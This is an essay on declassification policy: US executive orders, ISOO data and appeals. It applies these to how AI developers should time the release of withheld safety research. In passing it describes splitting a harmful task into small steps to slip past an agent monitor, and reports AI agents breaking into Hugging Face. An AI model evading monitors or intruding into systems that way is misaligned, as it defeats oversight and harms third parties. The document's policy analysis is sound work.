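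Reagan's 1982 order dropped the maximum period. Officials still had to set a date or event for declassification if they could. If they couldn't, they could write "Originating Agency's Determination Required", which kept the document secret until the agency reviewed it. From the 1988 fiscal year, officials set a date or event on only 7% of documents. ISOO estimated that they could have done so on 10% to 18%.

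ISOO officials attributed the use of the open-ended marking to convenience and excessive caution. It was quick to apply, and nobody questioned it or punished its misuse. Many computers inserted it by default. GAO auditors found it on documents about travel plans and personnel appointments as often as on those about intelligence or military exercises. None of the 226 documents they read at two State Department bureaus had a declassification date or event, although staff agreed that 36 could have had one. At a Pentagon policy office, 11 of 120 documents had one, and most of those 11 were letters about military aid to other countries, for which a manual set the declassification rules.

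The manual's success suggests that officials will use a date someone has already chosen. Asking them to choose one for each document would have achieved much less, because at least 82% of documents would have had neither a date nor an event even if officials had set one wherever ISOO thought it possible. GAO therefore recommended a maximum period of more than six but less than 30 years, after which information would be released without review unless it belonged to an exempt category. Clinton adopted much of this two years later. The White House's *Highlights of the New Executive Order on Classified National Security Information* (1995) describes a ten-year limit on most new secrets and automatic release at 25 years.

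The one respectable reason officials had to avoid the six-year rule was that ISOO and agency reviewers believed it was releasing information that clearly needed longer protection. If a period is too short for the material, conscientious staff will look for a way around it, which careless colleagues will then use too.

Most reviews took place at thirty years, which was clearly too long for most records. In the 1992 fiscal year, reviewers declassified 88% of the almost 11 million older pages they examined. They also released, at least in part, more than 90% of the newer material that people requested. The requests are weaker evidence, because people tend to ask for documents they have a chance of getting, and a partial release may leave out the important passages. Neither figure shows that six years would have been right.

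### When the date arrives

Automatic declassification takes a lot of work because staff read records before the deadline to find information that qualifies for an exemption or belongs to another agency. Agencies told ISOO that they had the equivalent of 390 full-time employees on automatic declassification in fiscal year 2024.

Scheduled declassification has often fallen behind. David recounts in *Can We Finally See Those Records?* that presidents after Clinton pushed back the deadlines of the 25-year programme and added grounds for exemption. Obama gave a new National Declassification Center until December 2013 to deal with a backlog of several hundred million pages. The centre had finished about 118 million of 357 million pages by mid-2013, according to *New From NARA* (Price, 2013).

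Declassification reviews still run past their legal deadlines. By law, the State Department must publish its documentary history of American foreign policy within 30 years of the events, and other agencies have 120 days to review each volume. The State Department's *Report to Congress on The Foreign Relations of the United States*, from February 2026, lists 46 volumes in declassification review, 25 of them for five years or more. According to the report, many reviews take a decade or longer, partly because agencies give priority to lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests.

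People who appeal against secrecy wait even longer. In the 2024 fiscal year the appeals panel decided 14 requests for declassification, closed 44 others and received 34 new ones, which cut the queue by 24. At that rate, the about 1,200 requests still pending would take 50 years to clear. One case it decided, apparently filed in 2014, concerned papers on American involvement in Laos in 1961. The panel released the papers in full after the agency had withheld all of them.

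Missing a deadline can also keep information secret until the public no longer needs it. The commission on the September 11 attacks wanted its records released, but the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) notes that some remain classified, including a 7,000-word summary of intelligence reports to the President about al-Qaeda. The commission was meant to recommend how to prevent another attack, and readers would have learned most from that summary while the government was deciding what to change.

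In 1992 the National Archives had about 304 million pages awaiting review and estimated that only about 10% were classified. Agencies had sent secret and ordinary pages together, so archivists had to treat them all as secret. An AI developer has far fewer documents but could create the same problem on a small scale. If it stores restricted passages separately, it can publish the rest without rereading it. The State Department similarly now publishes each chapter of a volume as it clears review, so one disputed document no longer delays the whole volume.

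The schedule should also fix the day of publication. The National Archives' *NARA and Declassification* (2026) warns that some of the records it declassified this year may still need a freedom-of-information review before the public can see them. Similarly, if a company's lawyers start reviewing a paper only after its restriction ends, the public will have to wait past that date to read it.

### Faster schedules

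People who find flaws in software work with much shorter deadlines. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used programs, made 90 days a common standard. It warns the program's maker privately and publishes the details after 90 days, even if no fix exists. If the maker releases a fix in time, the team normally publishes 30 days after the release so that users can install it first.

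Disclosure deadlines for software flaws work because the person who found the flaw controls the information. A software maker that wants more time has to persuade an outsider who gains nothing from the delay. But an AI developer that finds a flaw in its own model can extend its own deadline indefinitely. It could make the deadline more credible by giving a copy of the finding to an outside evaluator with the right to publish it on the agreed date.

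For flaws that could help someone misuse biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting tiers lets a developer share the details more widely once it has fixed the flaw, or after a set period such as 12 months. Twelve months is about four times the standard period for software flaws, which may be reasonable because retraining a model can take longer than patching a program. But the schedule is optional, and sharing details more widely need not mean making them public. The Forum advises against any publication of findings that point to an exploitable flaw until someone has fixed it. It sets no time limit, so the public may never learn about a flaw that nobody fixes.

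Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on "strategic" papers sets the earliest day a paper can appear, not the latest, as a declassification date would. Researchers reportedly also had to persuade colleagues before they could publish, so a paper could stay unpublished long after the six months ended.

The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that the Financial Times spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one current researcher who could not imagine the company now publishing its work on the transformer, the 2017 design behind most of today's language models. Holding back such a method for six months has an obvious commercial purpose. The same delay is harder to justify for results that people needed while they were still using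 and choosing between the models, such as unflattering findings about Google's own models or the papers on weaknesses in OpenAI's that Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also describes.

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is an example of a schedule that ended in publication. When the company held back the larger versions in February, it promised to discuss the policy again in six months. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. In the meantime, researchers looked for misuse and studied how to detect text generated by the model, and OpenAI reported finding no strong evidence of misuse.

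OpenAI set a date for discussing the release of GPT-2 rather than for releasing it, so it could have held back the full model if the evidence had been bad. The case is weak evidence that staged release prevents harm, because the feared flood of fake news might not have come even if OpenAI had released the full model at once. Two Brown students also published their copy of the model in August, so for the last few months OpenAI was withholding something people could get elsewhere.

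### Events suited to AI research

Obama's classification order requires an agency that wants to keep a record secret beyond 25 years to name a date or a "specific and independently verifiable event" for its release. Developers should follow the same rule. "When the risk has fallen" would not qualify, because only the developer can decide whether that has happened.

| Event | Reason for secrecy that it removes | How it can go wrong |
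|---|---|---|
| Engineers fix the flaw | Attackers could exploit it | The developer decides what counts as fixed, and nobody can repair copies that people have downloaded |
| The developer retires the model | Attackers could use the details against it | The model's successor may have the same weakness |
| A new test replaces the old one | Leaked questions would spoil later scores | The developer may keep the old test for comparison |
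| A rival publishes the same finding | Others would learn something new | Every developer may wait for another to go first |

An outside evaluator can verify the first of these events. In the earlier example, splitting a harmful task into small steps got past the monitor in 12 of 200 trials. After the repair, the evaluator could rerun the 200 trials. If the method failed every time, its true success rate would probably be below 1.5%, and the company could publish how it had worked.

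Under Obama's order, a leak does not automatically declassify the information. This makes some sense because official confirmation would show an adversary that the leak is genuine. The argument is weaker when a rival company publishes its own research, because readers can judge that evidence for themselves. Even then, the developer should release only what the rival has made public. If the rival describes a flaw without explaining how to exploit it, the developer can keep the method secret.

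Any of these events might never happen, so each needs a latest date. A developer could restrict the monitor finding "until an evaluator confirms the repair, or until 1 December 2027, whichever comes first". Instructions for causing mass deaths are an exception, and may need only a date on which a review committee must reconsider them. Obama's order makes a similar exception for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

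### When publication starts to pay

Suppose a developer learns how to get past a common type of safeguard. Publishing the finding now would do 10 units of harm in the first month. This harm falls by 10% each month, whether or not the developer publishes, because attackers gradually rediscover the finding. Scientists would gain 4 units of value for every month they could read it.

| Months since discovery | Harm per month if public | Value per month, if constant | Value per month, if it falls by 15% a month |
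|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 0.6 |

If the value of publishing stays constant, publishing becomes worthwhile in month 9, when the harm first drops below 4. Publishing immediately would be about 25 units worse than waiting until then, so the developer is right to keep the research secret at first.

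When publication becomes worthwhile depends heavily on how fast others rediscover the finding. If the harm from publishing fell by 20% a month, the benefits would outweigh it from month 5. If it fell by 3% a month, they would outweigh it only from month 31. A developer can't know these rates precisely, but it can look at how quickly rivals reproduced its earlier findings. It should not classify every finding for the same length of time.

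The last column describes a reader with an urgent need, such as a regulator deciding whether to allow the model on the market. The value also starts at 4, but it falls by 15% a month because the decision gets made and newer models arrive. The harm falls too, but the value starts lower and falls faster, so publishing never does more good than harm.

An event can change this. Suppose engineers fix the safeguard in month 4, which cuts the harm to 1 unit a month, still falling by 10% each month. The value is then 2.1 units a month, still falling by 15%. Publishing in that month brings about 14 units of value in total and 10 of harm, so it is worthwhile. If publication waits another six months, the harm exceeds the value, which is a good reason to publish promptly once a fix is in place.

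If no fix arrives, the regulator can still read the finding in confidence. Suppose a confidential copy does 5% as much harm as publication, because it might leak. In the first month, it would then do half a unit of harm and 4 units of good.

A publication schedule therefore suits historians and scientists, who can use a finding years later, but it can't replace early access for overseers. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google published a six-page safety summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after offering the model to the public as a "preview". The lawmakers also complained that the summary lacked detail about outside tests and that Google wouldn't confirm whether government testers had taken part. Three weeks would be fast for declassification, but overseers needed the information before people started using the preview. Their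 deadline should depend on the decision they have to make rather than on when the developer made the discovery.

### What an extension should require

A serious argument against rigid deadlines is that publication is irreversible, so a developer that is unsure whether a finding is still dangerous can wait and publish later. The reviewers who thought Carter's six-year rule released too much had the same concern. A date chosen at the start is only a guess, and the developer may later learn that a flaw is worse than it seemed or that the fix doesn't work.

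But the argument for keeping the secret another month is just as strong every month. In the example with constant value, keeping it through month 9 loses only about 0.1 units, while keeping it for ten years, the American default, loses about 405. A regulator who approves a dangerous model without seeing the evidence also can't make that decision again.

A developer should be able to extend a restriction, but only by making a fresh case for it. Obama's executive order on classification is a good model. An agency that wants to keep information secret beyond 25 years must give notice at least a year ahead, describe the information in detail, explain why it must stay secret and propose a new date or event for its release. The appeals panel can refuse the exemption or order an earlier release. A year's notice would be far too long for an AI developer, but 30 days would be practical.

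A request to extend a restriction should cover specific passages, so that the rest is released on time. It should state the specific harm that publication would still do and what the developer has learned since it chose the original date. Someone who didn't impose the restriction should decide, preferably with an outside evaluator who can object. A second extension should require stronger evidence than the first, just as the US test for keeping information classified becomes stricter at 25 years.

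A restriction should end unless someone asks to extend it. Obama's order has a useful rule of this kind for old records that contain several agencies' secrets. Once the National Declassification Center refers such a record to an agency, the agency has a year to decide whether its information should stay classified. If it misses the deadline, that information is declassified automatically. Under Reagan's open-ended marking, by contrast, a document stayed secret if nobody reviewed it.

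Developers should also publish how many restrictions expired on time and how many they extended, which would reveal almost nothing about the secrets. Under President Carter, officials chose the longer classification period two-thirds of the time. If a company extended the same share of its restrictions, either its original dates were too early or its staff were avoiding them. An evaluator could read a sample of the extension requests to find out which.

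## Reviewing the tiers and correcting mistakes

A restriction with an expiry date ends eventually, but people who notice a mistake sooner need a way to correct it. They can appeal a single decision, such as the "Restricted" label on a paragraph about a developer's monitor. The organisation can also review the rule behind the label, such as a guide entry that tells staff to restrict "details of monitoring". A successful appeal removes the label from that paragraph, but staff will keep making the same mistake elsewhere until the organisation corrects the entry, which may be years after somebody needed the paragraph.

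American agencies are supposed to learn general lessons from individual cases, so they must consider the interagency appeals panel's earlier rulings when they decide whether to declassify a record. According to ISOO's *2015 Report to the President*, the panel's staff have posted newly released documents online since 2012, partly so that reviewers at other agencies can see them.

### Appeals against single decisions

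When government staff or contractors challenge a classification, Obama's order requires the agency to offer them a review by an impartial official or panel before any appeal to the interagency panel. They can also argue that unclassified information should be classified.

Outsiders have a harder task because they must describe a document precisely enough for the agency to find it with reasonable effort. This means they can't request a review of a document they have never heard of. The agency can decline the request if it reviewed the document in the past two years. It can also refuse to say whether a document exists if its existence is secret.

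In the 2015 fiscal year, agencies took an average of 270 days to resolve an outsider's first request. More than 14,000 requests had been pending for over a year, though people who persisted usually got something.

| Who reviewed outsiders' requests | Amount reviewed | Released in full | Released in part | Kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies, first request, 2015 | 391,103 pages | 62% | 28% | 10% |
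| Agencies, on appeal, 2015 | 14,308 pages | 32% | 42% | 26% |
| Interagency panel, 2015 | 447 documents | 23% | 70% | 7% |
| Interagency panel, 1996–2015 | 2,407 documents | 29% | 46% | 25% |

The panel now overrules agencies more often than it used to. *Rising Tide of Secrecy* (Blanton, 2005) quotes William Leonard, then head of ISOO, as saying in 2004 that the panel overrode agencies in whole or in part "60-some-odd percent of the time". In 2015 it did so for 93% of documents. Its members come mainly from departments that keep secrets themselves, and the CIA votes when a case involves its own information. The high rate of overruling is therefore good evidence that agencies had been too cautious in the cases that reached the panel.

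It is less clear how overcautious the classification was. The panel released most of the 2015 documents only in part, and a partial release could add one more paragraph or nearly the whole document. Some appeals also concern very old papers, such as those on Laos in 1961. An official may have been right to classify them at the time, even if the danger has since passed.

Challenges by insiders succeeded less often. Agencies reported 952 formal challenges in 2015. They upheld the classification in 403, overturned it at least partly in 411 and had not yet decided 138, so just over half of the decided challenges succeeded. Speaking for the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, Amey suggested in *Testimony of Scott Amey about the Burdens of Overclassification and Government Secrecy* that this 50% might be a rough estimate of overclassification throughout the system.

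The success rate of challenges isn't a reliable estimate of the share of documents that are needlessly secret, because people choose what to challenge. Suppose an agency has 10,000 secret documents, of which 1,000 are needlessly secret. Staff can often recognise an obvious mistake, so they challenge 5% of the needless secrets and only 0.5% of the others. That makes 50 justified challenges and 45 unjustified ones. If the agency decides every case correctly, 53% of challenges succeed, although only 10% of the documents are needlessly secret.

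The success rate might also be too low, because nobody challenges a needless secret that only its author has read, and an agency judging its own decisions may reject good challenges.

Challenges are also too rare to correct many mistakes. Agencies made almost 53 million classification decisions in 2015, about 55,000 for each formal challenge. Roughly a quarter of agencies did not report having a procedure for challenges. Although agencies had rejected 403 challenges, the interagency panel decided no appeals from insiders that year. The staff whose challenges were rejected may have accepted the answer or thought an appeal wasn't worth the trouble.

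Every review needs a reader who did not make the original decision. Amey describes a dispute at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which marked parts of an inspector general's report on airport computer security as too sensitive to publish. The inspector general objected that the passages described weaknesses common to almost all systems. The office that had marked them reviewed its own decision and upheld it, so the public got a redacted report.

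### Reviewing the guides

Agencies must also review their classification guides at least every five years (ISOO, 2022). They have to use an up-to-date assessment to check whether the information in each guide would still do damage if it came out, and publish an unclassified summary of the results.

The 2012 review covered 3,103 guides at 25 agencies. The agencies cancelled or merged 869 of them (Price, 2012, *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Report on Classification Guidance Reviews*). The Army's cuts mentioned earlier came in the next round, but the 2022 round may have changed less. The Department of State (2022) asked all its bureaus and offices to take part, but reported that it had neither added nor removed any major category of classified information. ISOO's *2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review (FCGR)* lists reports from 18 agencies but doesn't give the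 total number of guides they removed. The next round is due by 2027.

The 869 guides were 28% of the total, but that figure is a poor measure of how much information became public. An agency can reduce its number of guides by merging two of them without releasing anything, and a cancelled guide may cover a finished project that nobody writes about any more. A better measure would count the entries that agencies removed and the documents they could then release.

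The choice of reviewers is another weakness. Obama's order requires agencies to include subject experts and officials with the power to classify, but it doesn't require anyone from outside the agency. These reviewers know the material best, but some of them probably wrote the entries they are reviewing.

Five years between guide reviews is far too long for AI research, and some agencies take even longer. ISOO visited nine agencies in 2015 and found that two had guides they hadn't reviewed in more than ten years. It praised a research unit at another agency for reviewing its guides during regular checks of whether its projects were still viable, as often as every six months. An AI developer could review its guide whenever it releases a major model, since it will often have fixed old flaws and retired old tests by then. It could also review an entry early if several appeals against that entry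 succeed.

### A committee for information hazards

In July 2026, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposed a procedure for deciding which parts of a safety study are too dangerous to publish. A committee would have to approve each restriction. Its members would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who had no part in the study and at least one outside expert. They would have to record five things:

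- who could misuse the material, how and on what scale
- how plausible and how serious the harm is
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the danger
- how widely the team will share the material
- a date or event for reconsidering the restriction

If any answer is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. When the committee approves a restriction, it publishes a log entry listing the categories of material withheld, the level of disclosure, the re-evaluation date and the names of the members who signed. People can challenge the restriction, the choice of members or a failure to lift the restriction on time. A new committee then reviews the case, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the original decision.

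For the monitor finding in the earlier example, the entry might state that the developer is withholding test transcripts and the steps for getting past an agent monitor. It might add that an evaluator has both and that the committee will reconsider by 1 December 2027. An attacker would learn that a weakness exists but not how to exploit it.

The idea is promising but untested. *Epistemic Norms* describes a trial of its scoring system on eight research papers, but no trial of the committee.

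The committee's workload depends on how many cases it hears. If three people each spend three hours on a case, 500 cases a year take 4,500 hours, or about two and a half full-time jobs. A large developer can staff that. But if every restricted document needed its own hearing, 5,000 documents a year would take 25 full-time jobs, and members would soon sign forms without reading them. The committee should therefore rule on new kinds of secret and let staff apply its rulings to later documents, as they would with a classification guide.

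If only one developer adopts these rules, it also takes on a burden that its rivals avoid. *Epistemic Norms* suggests that conferences, funders or regulators could impose the rules on everyone. A conference can apply them to submitted papers, but not to research that a company never submits. Probably only regulators could apply them to the most sensitive work.

Legal exposure may worry companies more than cost. A signed statement that a flaw could cause serious harm would be very useful to anyone who later sued over that harm. Lawyers might advise the committee to write as little as possible, and outside experts might refuse to sign at all. The company could insure the experts. A safe-harbour rule like the one suggested for risk models could also stop plaintiffs from using an honest log entry as evidence of fault, as long as the company remained liable for how it handled the flaw.

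The outside expert adds little to the risk of leaks if hundreds of employees already know the secret. The public log is riskier, because an entry that appears a week after a filter update shows attackers where to look. The company could publish entries every three months under broad headings. For the few secrets whose existence is dangerous to reveal, it could give a sealed entry to a regulator. *Epistemic Norms* makes no such exception, although the American government does.

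The proposal's biggest weakness is that the company could control the committee. It doesn't specify who appoints the members, so the company would presumably choose them, and the outside expert would then have the same reason to be lenient that an assessor has. A company may also replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the relevant knowledge is proprietary, and it could claim that about almost anything. It would still need a named outside reviewer for claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk or that a model is safe enough to deploy. This requirement covers the most important claims, but it gives the company a reason to word its claims more modestly to avoid outside review.

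The voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s had a better appeals committee, because someone outside the NSA chose most of its members. A regulator could similarly appoint most of a developer's committee.

Even an independent committee sees only the cases that somebody brings to it. It may never hear of a study that managers drop before anyone proposes to publish it, so somebody has to go through the files to find such studies.

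### Auditing a sample

Suppose a developer has 5,000 withheld items, and an outside panel reads 200 of them, chosen at random. The panel decides that the developer withheld 48 needlessly, a rate of 24%. The usual margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.06

or six percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 18% and 30%, which means that the developer is needlessly withholding between 900 and 1,500 items. To halve the margin, the panel would have to read 800 items.

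This calculation accounts only for sampling error, not for the panel's mistakes. Suppose the panel recognises 90% of needless secrets but also wrongly labels 10% of justified secrets needless. If 35 of the 200 items were needless secrets, the panel would correctly flag about 31 or 32 of them and wrongly flag 16 or 17 others, for a total of 48. It would report a rate of 24% when the true rate was 17.5%. Two people should judge each item separately so that readers can see how often they disagree, and the developer should be able to explain a danger before the panel decides.

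The panel also needs a complete list to draw from. ISOO typically asks an agency for 200 documents from the past two years. In 2015, three of the nine agencies it visited couldn't supply even half of that, although they had reported producing 35 to 170 times as many. Either their counts were wrong or their security staff couldn't access the documents. At an AI developer, the panel could check the list of studies against records of who used the company's computers and for what, making it harder to leave out an awkward experiment.

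The developer can't tell what to fix from an overall rate, so the panel should break down the result by the reason given for withholding each item, as in this invented example.

| Reason for withholding | Items read | Needlessly withheld | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse or evasion of safeguards | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| Test contamination | 50 | 9 | 18% |
| Could accelerate other developers | 60 | 30 | 50% |
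| Total | 200 | 48 | 24% |

The 50% rate has a margin of error of about 13 points because it is based on only 60 items, but it is still clearly higher than the other rates. The developer should rewrite its rule on acceleration and reconsider everything it withheld under that rule. Telling all staff to be more open would be a mistake, because most of the secrecy about misuse is justified.

The audit must also count harmful releases. The National Archives audit found that agencies sometimes release records that should stay secret. If an audit counts only research that was kept secret needlessly, a developer can improve its score by publishing recklessly.

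Suppose the developer in the example has also published 2,000 items, 20 of them harmful, and that a harmful release is 20 times as bad as a needless secret. If each needless secret counts as one unit of harm, its 1,200 needless secrets add up to 1,200 units and its harmful releases to 400, for a total of 1,600. After the audit, it hurriedly releases 600 of the needless secrets but also 40 items that it should have kept secret. The rate of needless secrecy falls from 24% to about 14%, but the total harm rises to 1,800 units because there are now 60 harmful releases.

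When ISOO assesses how agencies review old records, it counts both records that an agency tried to keep secret without permission and records in which it failed to notice another agency's secret. The average score rose from 79 in 2008, when ISOO assessed 22 agencies, to 99 in 2015, when it assessed six. Different agencies took part each year, and the assessors check whether reviewers follow the rules, not whether the rules are sensible. Still, the scores suggest that an audit can penalise careless releases without sacrificing openness.

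Harmful releases are harder to find by sampling because they are rare. If 1% of a developer's publications are harmful, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none. So the panel should also read every publication that staff considered borderline, and check whether known attacks used anything the developer had published. It should report how many harmful releases it found without naming them, since attackers could use the names to find them.

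An audit also achieves little if nobody acts on it. In 2015, 43.5% of agencies did not report that they were correcting all the weaknesses found in their own inspections. A developer should have a deadline for releasing the needlessly secret research in the sample, and the panel should publish whether the developer met it.

### Staff who think something is wrongly withheld

Employees see far more of a company's secrets than any audit panel, so they are well placed to notice mistakes. But Obama's order protects people who make good-faith challenges only if they use the procedure, and it doesn't let them give the secret to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

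A recent dispute at OpenAI shows how much that difference matters. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently.

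*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that three fired safety researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct that it said clearly violated its policies, but it gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

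The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

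In a joint letter, they denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking concerns to the news site The Information about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They added that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, which may be confidential, and the researchers have their reputations to defend. The three cases may also differ. Wang says hers concerned access to an email account, which has little to do with whether OpenAI withholds too much research.

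Even a rule copied from Obama's order might not have protected them. Neither side has said publicly that they lost their jobs for formally challenging a restriction, and an official who gave secrets to an unauthorised outsider would face punishment. But OpenAI had invited METR in. Staff who work with an assessor need a written list of what they may share and a person who can quickly settle doubtful cases. Such a list would make it much easier to judge whether Korbak had broken a rule.

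The researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or limiting what outside assessors could see. OpenAI did not end the work, and in November it named METR as an embedded assessor. The effect on OpenAI's remaining staff is harder to observe. Forlini reports that, according to the letter, communications about the dismissals had made current employees "afraid to speak" up.

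Unclear rules have also hurt government employees. Amey recounts that in 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, received an unmarked text message about cuts to air-marshal coverage during a heightened hijacking alert. He complained to his superiors and an inspector general. When that failed, he told a reporter, and the government later admitted the plan was a mistake. The TSA fired him in 2006 for disclosing sensitive information, but didn't formally label the message sensitive until four months later. He won his case in the Supreme Court in 2015. The message was never classified, so the order's protection for challenges didn't cover it.

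A developer could avoid much of this by punishing people only for sharing material that carried a label at the time or that a written rule clearly covered. It should let any employee challenge a restriction, and someone who didn't impose the restriction should reply with written reasons within 30 days. If the employee still disagrees, they could appeal to an evaluator who already has access to the material, which would add little risk of a leak. The developer should also show the evaluator its reasons before dismissing anyone whose challenge is still pending.

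These rules wouldn't stop a manager determined to find a pretext, and a company must still be able to dismiss people who leak dangerous material. But they would give honest staff a safer option than staying silent or going to a reporter.

The developer should also publish how many challenges it receives, though a low number isn't necessarily good news. If the audit suggests that 1,200 secrets are needless and staff have challenged none of them, staff may not know enough about one another's work to notice, or they may be afraid to object. The audit panel could interview some staff in confidence to find out why.
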